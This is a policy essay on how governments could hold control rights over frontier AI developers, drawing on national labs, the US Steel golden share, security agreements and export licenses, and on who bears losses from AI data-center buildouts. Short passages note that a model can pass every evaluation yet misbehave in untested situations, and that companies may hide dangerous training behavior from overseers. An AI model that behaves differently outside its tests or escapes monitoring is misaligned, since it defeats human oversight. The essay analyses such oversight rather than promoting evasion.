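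They argue that each inspection takes time from the people who know the most about the hazards. If five offices ask a laboratory for similar safety data, its engineers prepare five reports, and the laboratory may be no safer. Officials who can be blamed for an accident but get no credit for faster research also tend to add rules and rarely remove them.

Y-12 is the obvious counterexample, since officials there stood back and the cameras stayed broken. The plant had plenty of rules and inspections, but it needed someone with the authority and expertise to recognize that the repairs mattered and insist on them. The 2014 panel also wanted officials who could do this, and it treated Naval Reactors as a model because that program's federal staff understand the technology well enough to challenge a contractor's engineers.

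The panel also wanted to replace award fees with fixed ones, so that officials would spend less time grading contractors. Naval Reactors' laboratory contract with Fluor is the only one of the 24 that already pays only a fixed fee. Naval Reactors' success suggests that an expert customer can do without award fees, but a less capable agency that dropped them might just lose a way to put pressure on its contractor.

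The NNSA has tried to streamline its work since 2022 through its Enhanced Mission Delivery Initiative. One resulting change at Los Alamos made some purchases days or weeks faster. That is useful, but much smaller than the change in the relationship that the two panels wanted.

### What an AI project could copy

The laboratories' most useful feature is that the workforce stays when the contractor leaves. A government could get the same protection for an AI project by requiring a separate company, with its own engineers, that a new operator could take over. The leading companies would probably resist, because they would have to give up scarce researchers to an organization that a competitor might later run.

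An award fee like Los Alamos's would work poorly in an AI project. On the same terms, a project with a $50 billion annual budget would have about $270 million of award fee at risk, and the operator would lose about $30 million in a year like Triad's. A leading AI developer could ignore a loss of that size if cutting corners helped its commercial products. The government would need a stronger threat, such as stopping the project or excluding the company from the next one.

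Independent audits would transfer easily to AI partnerships and cost very little compared with the computing. They would have to begin with the first payment, since the Energy Department took 27 years to decide that its contractors shouldn't audit themselves. A financial auditor can establish only whether a training run cost what the contractor claimed, so someone else has to judge the model.

Judging a model is much harder than judging most of what a weapons plant makes. Inspectors can measure a plutonium pit and reject it if it doesn't meet the specification. A model can pass every test its evaluators think of and still behave badly in a situation they didn't consider. AI accidents may also be less visible. The repository had a monitor that detected radiation, but if a model did something dangerous during training, the company might be the only one to know. Late notices to overseers, like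 Triad's, would be more worrying in that setting.

Nuclear weapons pose a similar problem because the government can no longer test them by detonating them. It relies partly on Los Alamos and Livermore to review each other's warheads. An AI project could similarly pay a second laboratory to look for faults in the first one's models, with full access to the weights and training records. The reviewers might share the builders' blind spots, but they would have the expertise to find faults and a professional incentive to do so.

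The government would still need its own experts to decide which laboratory was right. It has some at its AI evaluation center, which already tests frontier models, but the Energy Department may not be ready for the job. The department's inspector general reported in December 2025 that it had no department-wide framework for governing AI, according to MeriTalk. Pay is another obstacle. The inspector general found that contractors paid some audit managers more than twice what federal employees earned for the same work, and the gap is probably much wider for people who can train frontier models. Naval Reactors, a government program, has built up this kind of expertise, but it has had more than 70 years to do so.

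## What control rights a government can hold, and which have worked

The US government owns its national laboratories and can replace the organizations that run them. It owns almost none of the frontier AI industry, so its power over a developer must come from a statute, a contract or a shareholding. Supporters of every partnership model claim that it gives the public enough control, because the government can set conditions as a landlord, write demands into a contract as a customer, or vote as a shareholder. These claims are easier to judge by looking at what happened when officials used such powers.

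### The golden share in US Steel

The US government got its golden share in US Steel in June 2025, when Nippon Steel bought the company. Other countries have used such shares for decades. Britain holds one in the arms maker BAE Systems and Brazil has one in the aircraft maker Embraer, according to The Deep Dive's *Trump Admin OKs US Steel Buyout*. But a former Justice Department official told S&P Global that it was "not normal" for the US government to get shares in a company whose foreign takeover it was reviewing.

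Spotlight PA's *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025) lists what needs the government's consent:

- reducing the investments that Nippon Steel promised to make
- changing US Steel's name or moving its headquarters
- closing or idling its plants
- moving production or jobs out of the United States
- buying competing American businesses
- certain decisions on trade, labor and foreign sourcing

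The government got these vetoes by using Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president block foreign takeovers on security grounds, a decision courts have little power to review. The Deep Dive suggests that shareholders might sue US Steel's directors for accepting the share, but Nippon Steel now owns the whole company and agreed to the terms.

The first test of the golden share came within three months. In early September 2025, US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City Works in Illinois, though it promised to keep paying the roughly 800 workers. It reversed the decision on September 19. The White House then said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned the company that Trump would use the golden share, according to WTTW's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision* (2025).

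In CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*, US Steel's chief executive later denied that Trump had vetoed the decision and said rising demand had since led the company to restart a blast furnace there. In Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026), he said the share hadn't changed the company's strategy. Lutnick was vague when asked on the deal's first anniversary whether the government had used the share, answering "a little bit" and describing the approach as "noses in, fingers out" (CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel*).

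These accounts are compatible if Lutnick threatened a veto and US Steel backed down before Trump had to issue one. The White House had a reason to exaggerate its role and Burritt had a reason to play it down. But US Steel gave no other explanation at the time, so the share probably changed the decision.

The threat was easy to make because US Steel had announced its plan in advance and the veto clearly covered idling a plant. But the protection expires in 2027 for Granite City and in 2035 for the company's other plants.

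### Directors, observers and China's 1 percent shares

Trump (2025) appointed a director of US Steel and, in the same letter, gave William Kimmitt, the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade, authority over the vetoes. A director can see internal documents and question managers, but usually has only one vote and a legal duty to the company. An observer can attend meetings but can't vote.

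After the 2008 financial crisis, the Treasury could appoint up to two directors at most rescued banks that missed six dividend payments. It sent observers to many struggling banks first and began appointing directors in 2011. The banks had accepted this right in their rescue contracts and would have had trouble challenging it because a missed payment is easy to prove. An AI developer's contract could use a similarly clear trigger, such as a failure to report a serious security breach within 72 hours.

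In China, state investors use very small stakes to get board seats at internet companies. In 2020 an entity linked to the China Internet Investment Fund paid about 10.7 million yuan for 1 percent of a subsidiary of Weibo, a social media company. According to Weibo's filings, the investor can appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto some decisions about content and future financing.

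It is hard to tell how much this share adds to the government's control over Weibo, because Chinese regulators can already order the company to delete posts or suspend its services, and it has little chance of defeating them in court. The director may matter more as a source of early information, since outside regulators learn about many decisions only after managers have made them.

The table shows how loosely ownership and control are connected.

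| Company or project | Government's stake | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 2009 | About 61% | Electing directors, with a promise to stay out of daily management |
| Intel, 2025 | 9.9% | A vote that usually has to follow the board |
| Weibo subsidiary, 2020 | 1% | One of three directors, and vetoes over some content and financing |
| US Steel, 2025 | One share with no economic value | One director, and vetoes over plant closures and other decisions |
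| EU gigafactory, as planned | None | Approval of ownership changes and risky foreign customers |

General Motors' experience also shows that a lender can have more power than a shareholder. The Obama administration was able to force out the company's chief executive in March 2009, before the government owned any of its shares, because the company needed federal loans to survive. Frontier developers with plenty of private investors are under much less pressure to accept such terms.

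### Conditions on land, grants and inventions

A lease covenant is a promise that the tenant makes to the landlord. In 2014 a Google subsidiary agreed to lease Moffett Field, a NASA airfield in Silicon Valley, for 60 years. It promised to restore Hangar One, an enormous airship hangar with toxic materials in its structure, and began the work in 2022. Google wanted the airfield, so the government got a repair it had struggled to pay for.

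Either party to a lease can sue if the other breaks it, but neighbors and the general public usually can't. No developer had signed a lease containing the security terms in President Biden's order before President Trump revoked it, so nobody knows how well those terms would have worked.

A grant clawback lets the government recover its money if the recipient breaks a promise. General Motors received more than $60 million in Ohio tax credits and promised to keep its Lordstown factory open, but it stopped making cars there in 2019, many years before the commitment ended. Ohio made the company repay $28 million and spend another $12 million on local programs. The company could have contested the amount, and the state had no power to make it reopen the factory.

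The same weakness would be more serious in AI. Suppose a developer has received a $100 million grant on the condition that it delays any model that fails a safety test. If releasing the model early would earn $1 billion, the developer can repay the grant and still come out $900 million ahead. A clawback therefore suits promises about jobs and buildings better than promises to avoid a catastrophe.

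The government also has rights in inventions it pays for. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university or company can own a patent on federally funded work, but the government can use the invention without paying royalties. If the owner doesn't make the invention available, or health or safety needs go unmet, an agency can "march in" and require the owner to license it to someone else. The owner can appeal to a federal court.

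By 2025 no agency had ever used march-in rights to force a license, although patients' groups had repeatedly asked the National Institutes of Health to do so for expensive drugs. That August, Lutnick threatened to use them against Harvard during the administration's dispute with the university. March-in rights would be of little use against a leading AI developer, because private investors paid for most of the work and the developer protects its models mainly through secrecy, not patents.

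### Security agreements for foreign-owned contractors

If a foreign company owns an American defense contractor, the Pentagon can require a security agreement before it lets the contractor see classified information. BAE Systems' American subsidiary works under such an agreement. American directors with security clearances serve on its board, a board committee oversees security, and the subsidiary limits what its British parent can learn.

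The Pentagon can withdraw the contractor's clearance if the contractor breaks the agreement, and courts rarely overturn clearance decisions. BAE's American business has won a lot of classified work under this arrangement, which suggests that strict controls don't have to ruin a company commercially.

The security agreement a company accepts in order to hold a clearance is probably the best existing model for protecting frontier AI. It governs access to sensitive information at all times, whereas US Steel's golden share applies only when the company proposes one of the listed changes. A similar agreement with an AI developer could cover foreign investors, background checks for staff and access to model weights. A developer without classified work doesn't need a clearance, so the government would have to offer it something else in exchange.

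### Orders and licenses

Under the Defense Production Act, the government can require a company to accept a contract and fill it before its other orders. Deliberate refusal can be a crime. In April 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services used this power to order 30,000 ventilators from General Motors for $489 million. The company delivered them by early September, although it had started preparing before the order.

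This kind of order works best for goods that a company already makes or has agreed to make. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, observes that the government has usually used the act to make neglected production profitable. It also argues that AI developers increasingly resemble heavy industry because they control so much land, power and computing equipment.

Using the act to change an AI model would be harder. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. When Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic, the company could have argued that it didn't sell a version of Claude without its usage limits. Hegseth never issued the order, so no court ruled on the question.

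Export licenses are a more proven source of pressure. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chips to China, and the company took a charge of about $4.5 billion for inventory and purchases it no longer needed. The department reversed its position in July. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review, so a company has little recourse beyond lobbying.

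An export license gives a government more power than most contractual rights do, because officials can change the rules without the company's agreement. But it applies only to exports, so a developer that trains a model in Texas for American customers may not need one.

### Which powers reach a frontier developer's decisions

Most of these powers cover factories, money or shipments. But the most dangerous decisions at an AI company may be to start a training run, leave the model's weights poorly protected, use the model internally, release it, or keep it running after something goes wrong.

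The federal government came closest to supervising training under Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump has since revoked. The order used the Defense Production Act to make companies share test results and report plans to train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. But companies never had to run particular tests, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, or get permission to continue.

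Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the same act, read literally, might let a state project monopolize computing and shut out private training runs. She notes that this reading is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

A golden share could give the government a clearer veto, but its terms would have to define a training run. If a developer needed consent for any run above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, it could train a model with 90 percent of that amount and then improve it in several smaller runs without asking. The terms would therefore have to count all the computing used to train and improve a model, and inspectors would need records to check the total.

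Protecting weights requires continuous supervision. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Under such a rule, the government could punish a company that sent its weights abroad without a license, but the rule wouldn't by itself make the company's computers hard to break into.

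Contracts could require that protection, though officials would first have to decide what counts as good enough. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked developing protocols for auditing AI companies' security as the seventh most important task in the field, which suggests that auditors don't yet have an accepted standard. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, but RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations for bias.

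A veto over release wouldn't stop a company from using an unreleased model internally for months to write code or conduct research. Such use is easy to overlook because the public never sees it. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed American and EU legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually cover internal use. A developer would probably dispute that reading, so a new contract should mention internal use explicitly.

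California's 2025 frontier AI law partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state attorney general can go to court to enforce this requirement and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not give the state the power to approve internal use.

Release is the easiest decision to control because it is public and happens at a definite time. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict access to a dangerous general-purpose model in the European market or withdraw it, and the developer can challenge the decision in court. But if the developer has published the weights, other people may already have copies, and an order to the developer would not remove them.

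US Steel's golden share lets the government veto changes such as plant closures, but shutting down a dangerous model that is already running requires the power to order a change. A contract could require the developer to suspend a model within an hour of a written order, at every site that holds a copy, and to test the procedure twice a year. None of the American deals described so far is known to contain such a clause.

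### The promises of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This shows that officials can influence a release without a formal veto, at least when a company is willing to cooperate. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just watched the Pentagon try to blacklist Anthropic and might not have felt free to do so.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, covers more companies. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main commitments. Each company promises to:

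1. monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems
2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems

The first commitment is broader than most existing government powers because it covers training as well as release. But the companies choose their own auditors. The accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to develop standards. An outside auditor is more independent than the Energy Department contractors who audited their own costs, but one who wants repeat business still has a reason to be lenient.

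*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the companies later agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and wanted the oversight committee to meet by January 31, 2027. Governments can use these deadlines to check whether the companies did so, but not whether the auditors found anything or could make a company act on it.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed closer supervision, with outside evaluators working inside frontier companies. He committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could notice a dangerous ability during training or internal use, before an ordinary auditor arrived.

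Neither the accord nor the pledges give the government an enforceable right to stop a model. If a company falsely told customers that an auditor had approved its controls, the Federal Trade Commission might sue it for deception. A written contract could also let an evaluator sue for access, but the company might be able to end it. The government could make the promises more durable by writing them into a purchase contract, a lease or the conditions of an export license. Congress could also turn them into law, which the accord says may make sense as the technology develops.

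### Control without nationalization

Some AI governance researchers expect the US government to acquire control rights over AI companies gradually, a process they call "soft nationalization." It might place a liaison in each company, then require security clearances for senior researchers, and later require its approval for the largest training runs. The government would take each step in response to a new security concern. The companies would keep their shareholders, and the government would not have to buy businesses worth trillions of dollars.

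"Nationalization" is a rather broad term. Federal inspectors work full time at American nuclear power plants, yet few people would call those plants nationalized. It is more useful to ask which decisions need an official's consent than to look for the point at which regulation becomes nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* also warns that the word can hide as much as it explains. It reports that the American and Chinese governments are increasing their oversight, and predicts that any complete takeover will depend on how they see the risks and on possible leaps in AI.

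Events in 2026 fit the gradual account fairly well. The Pentagon punished a supplier over its contract terms, OpenAI delayed a model on request, and six companies accepted a White House accord, but the government did not take ownership of a frontier developer. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious groups. Its announced job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead, so it is not yet an inspection body.

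But these steps were mostly informal, and informal power may not accumulate the way the researchers expect. A later president would inherit a golden share or a statute, but not OpenAI's willingness to agree to a request.

### When the president holds the veto

Stronger rights would also give more power to whoever controls the executive branch. A president who could veto training runs could approve one company's run and delay its rival's, or demand that a model give friendlier answers about the administration. Political control of a frontier AI company could be worse than political control of a steel company, because AI models may be useful for surveillance and propaganda.

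The US Steel agreement already concentrates authority unusually. While Trump is president, the listed decisions need the written consent of "Donald J. Trump" or his designee. Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold that power. The White House told reporters that the share belonged to whoever was president, but Spotlight PA found that the wording applied specifically to Trump.

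Members of both parties have objected to this kind of intervention. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the libertarian senator Rand Paul and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer as united against it, and some of Trump's opponents see a move toward authoritarianism. A veto does at least make the president responsible for the outcome. Noah (2026) argues in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* that the golden share has put Trump in a difficult position.

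Investors may also stay away if the state asks for too much. South Korea's first two tenders for a national AI computing center drew no bids in 2025, when the government wanted a 51 percent public stake.

One safeguard is to require approval from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress hadn't authorized it. The Deep Dive reports that constitutional scholars see similarities between that case and the golden share, but Truman seized the mills against their owners' wishes, while Nippon Steel consented to the golden share. A law could cover such agreements by listing the control rights that officials may negotiate and requiring a congressional vote for anything stronger.

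Congress could also give the veto to someone other than the president. The technical board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a state AI project could also decide on private training runs. Its members would need fixed terms, because a president who could dismiss them at will would effectively keep the veto. The Supreme Court has become more skeptical of limits on the president's power to remove officials, so this protection might not survive a legal challenge.

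Courts are another check, and European judges have ruled against golden shares. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against the British government's golden share in the airport operator BAA because it restricted the free movement of capital. American courts offer less certain protection because judges have limited power to review foreign takeover decisions and export licenses, and a company that accepted a deal under pressure may prefer not to sue. If Congress creates a veto over training runs, it could require written reasons for each veto and a court decision within 30 days, so that neither side could win by waiting.

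Sunset clauses would make officials justify their powers again. Congress has to renew most of the Defense Production Act periodically, which gives it a chance to narrow the law. An AI veto could expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. But a company might postpone a risky project until the veto lapsed, so existing security duties should continue even if the power over new projects ends.

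Publishing the agreements would help with all of these checks. The full US Steel agreement is secret, although the companies have disclosed parts of it in securities filings. During the Granite City dispute, the United Steelworkers accused US Steel of trying to escape Nippon Steel's commitments. The company replied that it was complying fully, and the union couldn't check that claim against the full agreement. An AI agreement would need to keep some security details secret, but the government could still publish which decisions need consent, who gives it and when the power expires.

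## Who bears the losses, and what public support adds

Companies that accept a government veto usually want money or protection in return. The public can also lose money on privately funded buildouts, through tax exemptions, electricity bills, federal loans and the expectation of a rescue. Supporters of this model nevertheless say it avoids such a bargain because investors take all the risk.

### The backstop dispute

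In early November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal interviewer that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance its chips. A guarantee "can really drop the cost of the financing," she said, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'*. It would also let OpenAI borrow more for each dollar of its own money. Friar answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

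If a federal guarantee cut the interest rate on $10 billion of debt from 9 percent to 5 percent, the borrower would save $400 million a year, and the government would take on the risk that lenders had been charging for.

Friar corrected herself on LinkedIn the same day, writing that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments." David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, promised no federal bailout for AI, PYMNTS reports. He argued that if one frontier developer failed, others would take its place. Unnamed officials said a backstop was not on the table, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). But Trump's permitting order that July had told the Commerce Department to offer data centers loans and loan guarantees.

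OpenAI had already asked for a different kind of help in an October 27 letter to the White House science office. In the letter, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, proposed extending a 35 percent investment tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, data centers and grid equipment. Altman repeated the request after the dispute, according to Business Day's *OpenAI's Altman pushes US for wider Chips Act credit* (2025).

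In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren then told the White House that OpenAI also wanted loan guarantees for its commercial data centers. Her claim overstates the October letter, which requested loans and guarantees for manufacturers of products such as transformers and electrical steel. Her objection to the tax credit is better supported, because the credit would have gone directly to data centers.

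The credit could also have cost the public more than a guarantee. If the whole cost of a $10 billion data center qualified, the credit would be worth $3.5 billion whether or not the project succeeded. Guaranteeing $7 billion of the project's debt instead would have an expected cost of $350 million, if the chance of default were 10 percent and lenders could recover half of the money. Guarantees are dangerous because many borrowers might default together in a crash, when the government would have other rescues to pay for.

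### Nvidia's guarantee and Japan's money

At Portsmouth, the former uranium plant in Ohio, Nvidia has taken on the role Friar described. *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026) explains that OpenAI was unprofitable and had no investment-grade credit rating, so the site's developer, SoftBank's SB Energy, could borrow more cheaply if a financially stronger company guaranteed the rent. Nvidia later disclosed that it would guarantee up to $105 billion of rent and power payments there, according to *22 Cents on the Dollar*, from the blog Tech Trenches. Its guarantees for all projects totaled $118 billion in late October 2026, and it had not yet had to pay out on any of them.

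This keeps the first loss in private hands, but Nvidia and OpenAI could get into financial trouble at the same time. If OpenAI couldn't pay because demand for AI had collapsed, Nvidia's chip sales would probably be falling too.

SB Energy plans to build 9.2 gigawatts of gas power plants at Portsmouth for $33.3 billion, with money from Japan. Japan pledged up to $550 billion for American projects in return for a 15 percent cap on most US tariffs on its goods, and the US government chooses the projects, according to POWER, a trade magazine.

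Under their September 2025 memorandum, the United States and Japan split a project's available cash equally until Japan recovers its money with interest. After that, the United States gets 90 percent. If the Portsmouth plants produced $3 billion in available cash a year, Japan would get $1.5 billion and, ignoring interest, need about 22 years to recover its $33.3 billion. The United States would then collect $2.7 billion a year.

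If the data centers never fill up, Japan bears most of the loss, and much of its financing comes from state-backed institutions. The US government loses expected profits and has also given up some tariff revenue. In exchange, it got an unusually strong right to control the electricity, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has helped decide which AI company gets it.

The plants are still mostly at the planning stage. *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (Oil & Gas Watch, 2026) reports that Ohio regulators were considering the first 1.7 gigawatts in November 2026. Gearino (2026) reports in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* that analysts saw more potential problems than benefits in the project.

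### Tax exemptions

Most states exempt data centers from sales tax on equipment, and the cost has grown with the price and number of AI chips. Texas expected its exemption to cost $14.6 million in the 2014–15 budget period. The forecast for 2028–29 is $3.3 billion, more than 200 times as much, according to HPPR's *Texas lawmakers question billions in tax breaks for data centers* (2026).

Companies in Texas get the sales tax exemption for data centers immediately and have five years to meet its investment and job requirements. KRGV's *Texas' multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing* reports that officials had audited only 20 of the 138 qualified data centers and found six in breach. Those companies must pay the tax they were exempted from, which will be difficult for any that have gone bankrupt.

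Indiana gave Amazon a 50-year exemption for its campus at New Carlisle. Amazon's reported exemptions in the state rose from $50.5 million in 2024 to $561 million in 2025 (Smith and Bonilla Muñiz, 2026, *Indiana report details $825 million in data center tax breaks*). At Indiana's 7 percent sales tax rate, the 2025 figure implies about $8 billion of purchases. Amazon will need to replace its chips many times in 50 years, and each replacement could also be exempt.

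Counties often do better than states because they collect property tax. Loudoun County, Virginia, gets $1.2 billion a year from data centers, or 39 percent of its budget, according to Heckt, in *JLARC*. That reliance leaves the county badly exposed if the industry shrinks.

By June 2026, 28 of the 38 states with data center incentives had considered cutting or ending them that year, according to Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026).

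### Electricity bills

A utility that builds power plants and lines for a data center normally recovers the cost from customers over decades. If the data center closes early or never opens, regulators must decide how to divide the remaining cost between the utility's shareholders and its other customers.

Georgia Power has said it may need 10 gigawatts of new generation, about 80 percent of it for data centers, according to *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a University of Georgia study for the state's auditors. At Portsmouth's cost of about $3.6 billion per gigawatt, the data centers' share would cost $29 billion. If a quarter of that demand never appeared, $7 billion of power plants would lack their intended customers. Spread evenly over the utility's roughly 2.8 million customers, that is about $2,600 each before interest. The loss would be smaller if the utility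 could sell the power elsewhere.

The White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise by technology companies to pay for the power their data centers need, was meant to prevent this. Gairola reports in *OpenAI Pledges to Shield American Households From AI Data Center Power Costs* that a bill to make large users pay passed the House 417 to 3 in September 2026, but the Senate blocked it the next month in a 57–43 vote.

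In November OpenAI made its own promise to pay the full cost of its electricity and grid connections. It also offered to provide financial assurances before utilities start major spending, to protect other customers if it cancels a project. But Tech Trenches points out that the promise carries no penalties and covers only future campuses that OpenAI owns and runs. OpenAI leases most of its capacity, so at a site like Portsmouth, households' protection depends on the utility contracts and Nvidia's guarantee.

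### Energy Department loans

The Energy Department's loan office lends to power companies at low interest rates. In October 2025 it guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing by a subsidiary of American Electric Power to rebuild transmission lines. The next month it lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a Pennsylvania nuclear reactor whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy.

A loan to a regulated utility is fairly safe for federal taxpayers because the utility can usually raise its rates to repay it. That moves some of the risk from taxpayers to households, most of whom are also taxpayers. Constellation sells its power in a competitive market, so repayment of its loan depends more on Microsoft and other buyers.

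The office is best known for Solyndra, a solar manufacturer that went bankrupt in 2011 after borrowing nearly all of a $535 million guaranteed loan. It also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid the money in 2013, nine years early. Tesla's success didn't cover the loss on Solyndra, because a lender earns only interest. The government had warrants for about three million Tesla shares, but it lost them when the company repaid early.

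The office has lost about 3 percent of the money it lent across its whole portfolio, less than borrowers paid in interest. That is a good record for risky lending, but it doesn't show that the loans caused much investment, because an office could avoid losses entirely by lending only to companies that any bank would finance.

### When the main tenant stops paying

Suppose a developer spends $4 billion, $3.2 billion of it borrowed, on a campus on leased federal land. An AI company signs a 15-year lease and installs $8 billion of its own chips, which the state exempts from a 6.25 percent sales tax. A utility spends $600 million on a substation and lines and takes a $200 million deposit.

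After four years the AI company runs out of money and stops paying rent. The developer still owes $3 billion. It can't find another tenant at the old rent, so the lenders take over the campus and sell it for $2.4 billion.

| Party | Position before the default | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Owns $8 billion of chips, now old | Its business and most of the chips' original cost |
| Developer | Has put in $800 million | $800 million |
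| Lenders | Are owed $3 billion | $600 million |
| Utility | Has spent $600 million and recovered $100 million, besides the deposit | $300 million, split between shareholders and other customers |
| State | Has exempted $500 million of tax | The growth it expected in return |
| County | Expects $20 million a year in property tax | Some or all of that until the campus is busy again |
| Federal landowner | Collects $5 million a year in rent | Rent, and possibly the cost of clearing the site |

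The private investors lose the most, as supporters of private building say they will. But even though no government signed a guarantee, utility customers could lose up to $300 million, and the state has little chance of recovering its $500 million from a bankrupt company.

A guarantee or a larger deposit could change who pays. If a federal agency had guaranteed the developer's loan, taxpayers would owe the lenders $600 million. If Nvidia had guaranteed the rent, as it did at Portsmouth, the developer could keep paying everyone else as long as Nvidia paid. A deposit of $500 million instead of $200 million would have fully protected the utility's other customers.

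### The expectation of a rescue

Commentators on the right and left fear that the federal government would rescue AI companies despite promising not to. Horowitz's conservative commentary, *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites International Monetary Fund figures on 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies and their suppliers financed one another. The deals involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt. Because the companies are financially linked, one failure could spread quickly.

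Bond prices suggest that investors don't expect the federal government to rescue every company. In November 2026, insuring $100 of debt from CoreWeave, a cloud company that Nvidia backs, cost about $13 a year, and some of its bonds yielded almost 18 percent. Lenders who counted on a rescue would have accepted much lower yields. Investors may still expect a rescue for a larger company such as Nvidia, whose chief executive Trump had just helped reinstate.

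In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue from the left that the government can rescue AI companies covertly, through looser rules on data center debt, limits on liability for cyberattacks and a permitting bill that the Senate passed. These measures could help struggling companies, but calling them all bailouts goes too far, since faster permits also help healthy companies. The liability limits are closer to a bailout because they leave victims of a cyberattack with losses that a developer might otherwise have to cover.

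### How much would have been built anyway

Whether a tax exemption or loan is worth its cost depends on additionality, which economists express as the share of the investment that would not have happened "but for" the support. Nobody can observe the same state with and without an exemption at the same time, so researchers compare states with different tax rules, or the same state before and after a change.

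Justice and Shepherd estimate that Georgia's exemption caused 30 percent of the state's data center construction. Their estimate uses data on active, unfinished and announced data centers in all 50 states and accounts for competing exemptions in nearby states. A 2022 study had assumed 90 percent, based partly on earlier work in Virginia. Virginia's legislative auditors have since lowered their own assumption from 90–100 percent to about 50 percent.

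The exemption cost Georgia $474 million in the 2025 fiscal year. The researchers attribute 30 percent of the activity to the exemption, and that share produced about $42 million in other state taxes, or 9 cents for each dollar given up. Virginia got back 22 cents per dollar, according to *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (Potomac Local News, 2026). Neither figure includes local taxes.

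Both figures probably exaggerate the loss. If 30 percent of Georgia's data centers would never have come without the exemption, the state couldn't have taxed their equipment, so it gave up only the tax from the other 70 percent, or $332 million. After subtracting the $42 million in new taxes, the net loss is about $290 million, compared with $433 million in the study.

By this calculation, Georgia would break even if its exemption caused about 77 percent of the activity, and Virginia if its exemption caused about 69 percent. Both exemptions would be profitable under the old assumption of 90 percent, but they are expensive under the new estimates. The dispute is mainly over this share, which researchers can estimate only roughly.

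But repealing Georgia's exemption might not recover much of the money. A fiscal note from the Georgia General Assembly estimates that 82.4 percent of the exempt purchases would also qualify under a separate exemption for computer equipment.

Supporters of the exemption prefer to measure its effect on the whole economy. Justice and Shepherd estimate that each dollar of forgone tax adds $2.86 to Georgia's economy, compared with $1.32 if the state spent the dollar on public services. This counts in the exemption's favor, though some of the added value goes to owners in other states. Economy-wide effects are also easy to get wrong. Georgia's auditors first reported that data center construction had added $3.4 billion in 2025, then issued a correction, according to WABE's *Revised audit reveals Georgia data centers' economic impact massively overstated*. The university study, which counts only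 the 30 percent, puts the figure at about $1.1 billion.

The industry also argues that these exemptions aren't subsidies. Virginia's data center lobby compares the state's data center exemption to the one for manufacturing equipment, and the National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* defends such exemptions as good tax policy. Equal treatment is a reason for a state that already exempts factory machines to exempt servers too, but it isn't evidence that the exemption produces more computing.

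Indiana's report on its own exemptions argues that much of the investment would have gone elsewhere without them. The state's economic development agency, which recruits companies, helped write the report, so that claim deserves less weight than the statistical estimates from Georgia and Virginia.

State studies can also overstate the national effect, since American states compete for data centers much as Chinese cities compete for robot makers. If Georgia's exemption wins a data center from Alabama, Georgia can count it as additional, but the number of data centers in the United States stays the same.

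### Chip subsidies

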